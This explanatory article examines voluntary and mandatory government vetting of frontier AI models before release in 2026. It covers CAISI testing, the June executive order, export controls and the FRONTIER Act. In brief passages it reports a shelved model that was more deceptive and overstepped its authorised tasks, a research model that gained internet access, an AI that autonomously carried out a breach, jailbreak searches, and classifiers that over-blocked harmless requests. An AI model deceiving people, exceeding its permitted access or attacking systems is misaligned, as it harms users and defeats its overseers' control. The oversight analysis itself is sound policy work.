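# Voluntary and mandatory vetting of frontier AI models before release: what each can and cannot stop

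## What vetting before release means, and why it became a dispute in 2026

Pre-release vetting means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer offers it to users. The testers may only report what they find, or there may also be a gate, a point at which someone can delay, restrict or stop the release. The dispute is about whether frontier models should face such a gate and who should control it. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

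Lawmakers and officials define "frontier" differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, covers any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. It reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the director of the National Security Agency decides that its hacking skill passes a classified threshold. A developer can tell whether the bill covers its model by counting training operations, but has to ask the government whether the order does.

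### How a model reaches its users

A developer first trains a model by feeding text and other data through a neural network and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The US company Anthropic described the steps it took with its model Claude Mythos Preview in a system card, the technical report that a developer publishes alongside a model. Its researchers saved snapshots during training and also had a "helpful only" version without the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) that should stop a capable model from helping with harmful tasks. Early signs of unusual ability worried the company, so for the first time it held a model for a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use it widely, to get some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using it on February 24. Outside groups, including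 government bodies, tested it for dangers such as cyberattack, help with weapons and loss of control.

The public learned of Mythos Preview on April 7 through Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a limited preview for eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Organisations that get a model before the public does, or instead of it, are called trusted partners. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, though its safety policy did not require it to withhold it.

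Anthropic opened general access in June with a successor, Claude Fable 5, which customers reached through its servers and those of several cloud companies. Some developers go further and publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Who has the model and who can intervene change at each stage.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Who could intervene, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's researchers | The developer can stop the run; under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary could suspend development in an emergency |
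| Internal use | The developer's staff | The developer can hold the model for review; the same emergency power would apply |
| Outside testing | Invited testers | Testers can report a danger; the developer decides what to do about it |
| Limited preview | Trusted partners | The developer picks the partners; a government can press it to keep the list short |
| General access through servers | Customers and the public | The developer can tighten filters, close accounts or switch the model off; a government can order it to |
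| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nobody can recall the copies, so the last chance comes before publication |

Vetting at public release comes late in this sequence. Anthropic's staff had worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and the company found some of the problems in its safety processes only after that internal use. Federal officials seem to have noticed the gap. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration's testing framework would have companies limit employees' access during a 30-day government review and log who used the model. But officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, when staff may well have been using them for weeks.

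The other main distinction is between closed and open-weight models. Users reach a closed model only through servers run by its maker or a partner, so the maker can filter requests, keep logs and withdraw access. The maker of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have copies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes safeguards that mostly depend on control of the servers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests, but it also ran separate classifiers on the output as the model produced it, paused suspicious answers for a larger model to check, and reviewed flagged accounts. If the weights were released, only the trained refusals would go with them, and anyone who had the weights could alter those too.

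Policymakers disagree on what to do about this. The federal framework excludes open models, Axios reported, and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights among the "substantial modifications" that require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, suggested in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that one set of tests could apply to both open and closed frontier models.

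### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. Developers often give government evaluators a version with safeguards reduced or removed for this reason, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements and is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute. OpenAI ran this kind of test on GPT-5.6 Sol, using the Chromium and Firefox browsers. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete exploit by itself, and OpenAI concluded that it fell short of the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

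Safeguard testers test the product as customers will use it, looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past the defences. A narrow jailbreak works only in particular cases, while a universal one opens up a wide range of harmful tasks. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's teams worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government's testing body) and private groups to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), though the company thought someone probably would eventually.

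A reviewer needs both kinds of test, as Anthropic's June release illustrates. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for a small number of trusted partners. A capability test of the underlying model alone would give the same score for both. Yet Anthropic says Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, while Fable 5 offered attackers nothing unique. A tester who saw only Fable 5 would learn how hard the safeguards were to break, but little about what the model could do without them.

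Safeguards also have drawbacks that a capability score doesn't measure. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would expose only harmless material, and users complained. There is also no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so the government had no settled standard when it restricted both models in June over a reported bypass. The executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier would have been little help, since its threshold is based on capability.

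### Access, publication and the authority to block

Government "vetting" of a model can mean any of three powers, and an official can hold one without the others.

CAISI has access to models for testing, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST presented the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary improvements, and did not announce any power to stop a launch. Under the June order, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. That order also gives agencies no authority to turn this into mandatory licensing or preclearance.

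Testers can learn much about a model that is never published. The order makes the government's cyber benchmarking classified, with results going to developers and researchers "as appropriate". System cards are public, but developers write them. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, restrictions and risks when deploying it, with redactions for trade secrets and security. This requirement would give the public more information, but it would not give anyone the power to block a release.

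Authority to block a model can take two forms. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could still launch without asking permission first. Hassabis eventually wants something closer to a licence, under which a frontier model would have to pass its tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

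In practice, a government request can have the same effect as an order, though the two powers are easy to tell apart on paper. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI agreed and described the arrangement as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's situation. OpenAI also objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default". The government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, and OpenAI very likely had that in mind when it weighed the request.

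### How the dispute arose

The Trump administration had seemed unlikely to take up vetting, since on his first day in office Trump rescinded President Biden's order asking developers to perform safety evaluations, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the administration's first interest in government review before release to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic could withhold its own model, but this could delay the spread of such capabilities only briefly. By early May, according to Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched them.

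The main events of 2026 were these:

- April 7: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners.
- May 5: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it has with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- June 2: Trump signs the executive order on voluntary testing, weeks after pulling an earlier version with technology leaders already at the White House for the signing, as Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, recount.
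- June 12 to 30: Export controls bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, unable to check nationality, suspends both for everyone.
- June 26: OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The White House later clears a wider release, which Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, dates to July 9.
- July 14: Hassabis proposes an industry-funded standards body.
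- July 23: Three Republicans and three Democrats introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
- August 3: The White House says its voluntary framework is complete but does not publish it, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports.

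By mid-July the heads of three leading laboratories had each published a plan for outsiders to test frontier models before public release. The plans differ on who should oversee the testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would use access to AI models and markets to make countries and companies comply. Critics suspect that any of these plans would favor the largest companies, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, over start-ups, which do not.

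The August framework was unlikely to ease the dispute, because outside researchers and US allies had to guess at its rules. The White House shared the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### Five arrangements and four questions

Five ways to handle release decisions were under discussion by the end of that summer. Under voluntary testing, laboratories invite government testers but keep the final decision. Mandatory review would require a developer to undergo assessment by a government agency or a licensed private assessor, and some official could block the release. With vendor-controlled access, the company decides who may use the model and for what, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Export controls let a government restrict foreigners' access to a model on national security grounds. A self-regulatory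 organisation would be a private body, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency, that writes and enforces binding rules for its members. The usual template is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US securities brokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind within days of Hassabis's proposal.

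How much voluntary or mandatory vetting can achieve depends first on what a review can detect. Anthropic admitted that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Someone must also be accountable for mistakes, whether a dangerous model gets through or a government takes a harmless one away from its users. Every restriction also denies some people access, including some of the defenders who most need the model. The last question is whether vetting still works once anyone can download a model's weights, because four of the six stages in the table above come before the public has the model, and after the sixth nobody can cut off access to it.

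## Voluntary testing by laboratories and invited government testers

Under voluntary testing, a laboratory decides whether its model is fit for release, and government specialists see it beforehand only if the laboratory invites them. CAISI has worked with American developers on these terms since August 2024, when it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. Until OpenAI tried to launch GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, it was unclear whether the system would stay voluntary once officials wanted a model held back.

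### The case for leaving it voluntary

In early May the White House was considering a "review system" that would give the government first access to powerful new models. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law thought the president probably could not impose one and did not need to. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), they proposed a short testing period that laboratories would accept voluntarily.

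They start from the fact that a laboratory learns what a new model can do weeks or months before the people who will have to defend against it. UK AISI had found that Mythos could, with some reliability, run a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours. Small businesses, nonprofits and local election offices cannot prepare for such attacks if they first hear of the model on launch day.

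Under the plan, a laboratory would give CAISI its model two or three weeks before general release, and CAISI would evaluate it using public methods. If the results showed a threat to critical infrastructure or local government, CAISI would tell CISA, the federal agency that protects civilian networks. CISA's director would then have to judge whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". If so, the agency could use the existing Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to pay for vulnerability assessments, malware analysis and threat hunting for private companies and public bodies.

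Nobody in this plan can stop a release. Testing gives defenders a warning, and the model still goes out when the laboratory chooses.

Officials could also start voluntary testing at once, without a new law. The most likely statute for compelling tests is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used for a testing requirement in 2023, but Ball and Frazier find that no part of it fits. Title I lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other orders, and Title III helps pay for the production of critical materials. Title VII lets the Commerce Department gather information from industry, but lawyers usually take that to mean testimony, company books and site inspections, used to check the country's readiness for war. Compelling a company to hand over a model would require a much broader reading.

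Laboratories have reasons to agree to voluntary federal testing. No company wants to have skipped it just before a wave of cyberattacks. Ball and Frazier imagine a model with strong hacking skills being released days before the November elections, when a losing candidate could plausibly blame it for the result. They also expect laboratories to see a voluntary system as the best way to keep a mandatory one "off the table". CISA would have to guard what it learned as carefully as it guards private researchers' reports of software flaws, or companies would stop sharing information.

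Another argument for voluntary testing is that it combines the expertise of developers and government before a model is released. The developers know their models best. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump told reporters in September that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models". Government testers know about threats that a company may not be cleared to hear about. NIST also presents the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with fast changes in AI.

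The proposal has weak points. A model's general skill at hacking is not obviously a "specific" incident. Ball and Frazier think that putting such a model into mass use would probably qualify, but a cautious CISA director might wait for an actual attack, which would leave no warning time. Their explanation of why laboratories would cooperate also depends partly on the threat of something worse. And their list of statutes left out export controls, which the Commerce Department used five weeks later to force two of Anthropic's models offline. The administration did have a way to compel a laboratory, and it had shown that it would use it before it made any later request for cooperation.

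### What laboratories have stopped on their own

Testing begins inside the company, which usually has a written safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and sets a threshold for each. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI strengthened the safeguards anyway because the model was much more capable than its predecessors. The company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides how much weight to give the results.

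Companies do sometimes hold back their own models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public although its policy did not require this. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

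Federal testers might not have caught this, because the threshold in the June executive order measures hacking ability, which is a poor guide to whether a model deceives its users. OpenAI's staff were testing for a wider range of faults and could act with the company's authority when they found one.

OpenAI also paused work on models that were not yet up for release. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). An outside reviewer who sees only finished models would have been too late to catch either problem.

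However, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Executives had called for faster testing, and according to Duball's summary of the emails, the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the breach, which its AI carried out autonomously. Outsiders usually learn how a laboratory's internal dispute ended only when the company announces the result or someone leaks emails.

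One company's self-restraint also doesn't bind the others. Because OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview so quickly, Anthropic's decision to hold it back gave defenders only some extra weeks, which is roughly what Ball and Frazier hoped testing would provide.

### What the government gets to see

Laboratories that invite government testing deal mainly with CAISI, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the industry's primary point of contact for testing. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements with laboratories cover evaluation before and after release, as well as joint research. CAISI can test in classified settings and gets regular help from evaluators across the government through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who work on AI and national security.

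Developers often give CAISI versions of their models without full safeguards, which is considerable access for a body that cannot demand it. Some of this openness may well depend on the agreements being voluntary, because a developer that feared a penalty would have good reason to hand over only what the law required. But the count of more than 40 evaluations does not show how many models changed as a result, or whether any developer delayed a launch because of what CAISI found.

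The terms also change with the people in charge. CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI also had a new director, Chris Fall, whom MeriTalk described as "newly appointed" in May. He started at about the time that the number of developers with agreements rose from two to five. Within two months CAISI was testing GPT-5.6 while OpenAI waited to launch it.

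### What the June order added

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to design a procedure for this informal cooperation, in consultation with the Commerce Department and others. Section 3 of the order sets out how the procedure should work.

While a model is still under development, its developer can ask the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides based on the classified benchmark, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the director of CISA. If the model is covered, the government can have it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer can then choose those partners together.

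The word "other" makes the government the first of the trusted partners and means that the 30 days end when a limited preview begins, which may be weeks before the public launch. A developer that used all 30 days and then held a preview as long as GPT-5.6's would release its model publicly about six weeks after giving it to the government. The order includes no later step in which officials approve the public release.

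Much of the order concerns what defenders should do with the head start. It calls for a clearinghouse, run with industry, to find and check software flaws and coordinate patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is close to what Ball and Frazier had in mind, with the NSA added and more time for testing.

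Section 3 also states that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This clause prevents anyone from using section 3 to create such a requirement. It does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. White House officials have since cited the clause as a ban on such requirements, which is broader than its wording. Developers could not rely on it in court either, because the order's closing provisions state that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

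The agencies finished the framework at the start of August, roughly on time, but the White House shared it only with participating companies. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for details. Axios reported the outline, including the 30-day review and the exemption for open models, but outsiders cannot check whether the framework gives officials more say over a public launch than the order does.

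### GPT-5.6 and the word "voluntary"

OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 to the government before these testing arrangements existed. It had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, a source told Axios, and the White House had previewed the model's abilities. On June 24, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who, in Axios' paraphrase, wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' source said they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

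The preview opened on June 26 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the company also described offering names and receiving feedback from officials. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The memo seems the best guide to how OpenAI understood its position, since Altman had less reason to be diplomatic with staff.

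CAISI tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company announced a public launch for that Thursday. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirmed.

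This was legally voluntary, since the government issued no order to OpenAI and OpenAI broke no rule by planning an open launch. The company might have been cautious anyway, as it cited the limits of benchmarks and the model's new abilities in its announcement as reasons for a phased release.

Altman's public comments that day suggest otherwise, however. He called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch until the government asked it to restrict the release. The government's request therefore changed the decision that the company's own safety process had reached. OpenAI's early cooperation does not settle the question either. It shows that the company was willing to share the model before June 12, but the request to restrict it became public only after the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic. By then Altman knew what the department could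 do to a laboratory it disagreed with.

Nobody can say what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The company may have expected a penalty, or it may have valued good relations and a quick release. The release did come quickly. Altman had told staff that he hoped for a wider launch a "couple of weeks later", and the preview lasted 13 days. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days, during which even its American customers could not use them. A laboratory comparing the two cases would see little to gain from resisting.

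The delay may also have made the model safer. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). If CAISI found a serious weakness and OpenAI fixed it before millions of people had the model, this is the best evidence so far that voluntary testing works. But Altman did not say what the changes were, and they could as easily have been to the customer list or the wording of a policy.

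Altman thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next model to go more smoothly. His view is reasonable for a company that now knows whom to contact, but it offers little to a developer without OpenAI's contacts.

### The charge of de facto licensing

Some critics think that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concedes that no single step amounts to a licence but argues that the steps together do. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when it can be released to the public, though Congress has passed no law that explicitly lets it do so. The export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so the administration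 could get developers to comply with a request without issuing an order.

Critics from elsewhere in politics and academia agree with much of this. Ball, whose May proposal relied on laboratories taking part voluntarily, now says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Partisanship does not easily explain his criticism, since he had worked for this administration. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the same pattern of case-by-case interventions "shadow AI policy".

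The administration says a company needs no permission, so there can be no licence. This is legally accurate but hard to reconcile with what officials reportedly did. Lutnick wanted the model "tested and approved". Officials commented on, or approved, individual customers. OpenAI postponed a planned launch and went ahead after meetings with the government. A company may still wait for approval it doesn't legally need if it believes that launching without it would harm its interests.

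The Center for American Progress overstates its case in places. It calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order, but the order's disclaimer covers only what section 3 might authorise. It treats the reported clearance of GPT-5.6 as "formalizing" government approval, based on a single release and an account that the White House disputes. Two interventions in one month, both over models with unusual hacking skills, show that the government can get a delay when it wants one, which is what matters to a company planning its next launch, but they do not show that a developer must wait for approval every time.

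The think tank accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate". But it objects that the rules are secret and the power has no clear limits. It warns that an administration could quietly give a new model to one political party before an election and withhold it from the other. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

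This would give developers more protection than they had in June, but it would mean admitting that the system is compulsory. Ball and Frazier had hoped that voluntary testing would make such a law unnecessary. But their plan included a fixed testing period and public evaluation methods, and OpenAI had neither when it agreed to the preview. The GPT-5.6 episode is therefore only weak evidence against their plan, though it is stronger evidence that officials will not keep to such a plan when nothing obliges them to.

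### Promises with dates

The White House has since asked for broader promises. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough authority, accept independent audits and have a board committee review progress. Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Trump still opposed federal legislation, so for the time being the accord took the place of a law.

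A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, became responsible for following up, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force started work in October and told laboratories to report incidents of rogue behaviour. It met the signatories on December 3, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and the White House published deadlines that evening.

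By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce technical controls, including some to stop models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review whether they have kept to the accord.

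CAISI's testers examine a model, while an outside auditor working inside the company might see how managers treat warnings from their own staff. OpenAI reportedly failed to handle such warnings properly before the Hugging Face breach. The board committee would give the auditor someone to report to other than the executives who want to launch.

But each company hires its own auditor, and the pledges remain voluntary. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the deadline is for hiring an auditor, with no date by which the auditor has to finish any work. None of the dates depends on a release either, so a company could meet them all and still launch a model in February that its auditor had never examined.

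## Mandatory review by government or licensed assessors

Mandatory review requires a developer to accept an outside check on its models or safety work. Politicians and companies use the phrase for rules of very different strength. New York will soon require large developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents, while Senator Adam Schiff of California wants to forbid a release until a regulator has approved it.

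### The case for compulsion

Anthropic supported the first state laws on AI transparency, but by June 2026 it had decided that transparency was no longer enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why. In a few years, models had gone from barely being able to write code to the abilities of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expected the danger to keep growing with those abilities. It wanted the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" a dangerous release, which went further than existing law or any proposal then in Congress.

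The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took aviation as a model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can ground the aircraft later. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, summarises Amodei's essay as a proposal for FAA-style testing, after which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

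*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published in August by the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory review. It compares frontier models with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, and starts from the weakness of the voluntary system. A laboratory can leave that system at any time, and CAISI's budget of $15 million is too small for systematic testing, so officials improvise. Sexton's example is the June action against Fable 5, which followed another company's report of a jailbreak rather than any finding that the model was riskier than its rivals. In Sexton's view, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, yet officials took no action against it. When they lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, they did not explain what had made the model safe. Customers therefore cannot tell whether the government judged the model on the evidence or on its maker's relations with the White House.

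Sexton argues that a government veto over new models, which some people fear, is "already the status quo". The argument should appeal even to people who doubt that frontier models are very dangerous, because a written rule with deadlines would also protect developers from a sudden order.

The comparisons with other industries are less convincing. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator tests some of them after they go on sale, so cars are a precedent for binding standards but not for vetting before launch. Medicines fit better, since a manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. But drug trials measure what happens to patients, and engineers can calculate the loads on a wing, whereas Khan finds no agreed method for measuring whether a model might escape its developer's control, or even how far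 it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The FAA comparison therefore fits the authority Amodei wants better than it fits any test that authority could apply today.

### Four duties under one name

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the paper Khan was commenting on, also includes a mandatory test that no model can fail. By contrast, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals from December that would let the government stop a release: Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House. The table sorts the main American laws and proposals by the heaviest duty in each, though most also include some of the lighter ones.

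| Duty | What the developer must do | Can the result stop a release? | Laws and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | No | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |
| Audit | Let an outsider inspect its safety work | Not by itself; under the FRONTIER Act an assessor can alert the Commerce Secretary | Illinois's SB 315; the FRONTIER Act |
| Testing | Hand over the model before release | No | OpenAI's paper |
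| Clearance | Satisfy an assessor or regulator, or face a block | Yes | Anthropic's framework; the MONITOR Act; the SAFE AI Act |

### Disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

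Under both laws, the company decides what to promise. A developer would comply even if it set its danger thresholds very high and honestly reported that no model had reached them. Khan makes a similar complaint about the transparency reports in OpenAI's plan, where the laboratory would write both the framework and the report and choose what to redact.

Disclosure is still the easiest duty to impose quickly. The laboratories already publish frameworks and system cards, so lawmakers can copy the format. Auditors and whistleblowers can also hold a company to its published promises. Incident reporting is harder than it looks because someone has to define an incident. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, and Khan notes that four years later the government still hadn't settled which attacks it covers.

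### Audits, and how the FRONTIER Act judges adequacy

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July provides for two kinds of outside inspection, which apply to developers of different sizes.

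| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and report every three months on risks from internal use |
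| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also retain a licensed assessor for continuing review |

A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending figure to enter a higher tier. A company that spent $20 billion on training models for its own use and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Anthropic's proposal would cover such a company, because it requires a developer to meet only one of the two figures.

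The annual auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. This can expose violations, but a developer with a weak framework can still pass. For very large developers, the bill adds an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government, which must also judge whether the framework is good enough.

To be good enough, the developer's precautions must ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a single incident involving the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from one of a few causes, such as weapons help that people could not get from public sources, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from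 its developer's control.

Suppose an IVO expected a model to bring $3 billion in benefits and thought there was a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. On a simple calculation, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance of disaster were 5%, the expected loss would be $5 billion and the model would fail, though a more useful model could pass with the same risk. But the bill has no such formula. It assigns no dollar value to a life, and it does not require the IVO to consider whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about the same model, since both would be guessing at the probability of something that has never happened.

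Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to find every part of its plan adequate. The IVO would then get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If it found a weakness, it would recommend a remedy. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to give an opinion on whether that was enough. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order.

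Sexton likes the idea of private assessors, who might work faster than an agency and be harder for the White House to pressure, but notes that the bill does not require anyone to decide before a launch whether the model should be released. An IVO would have to report within seven days if it decided that new abilities or changes to a model had overturned its earlier findings, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. But the developer could launch without waiting for either.

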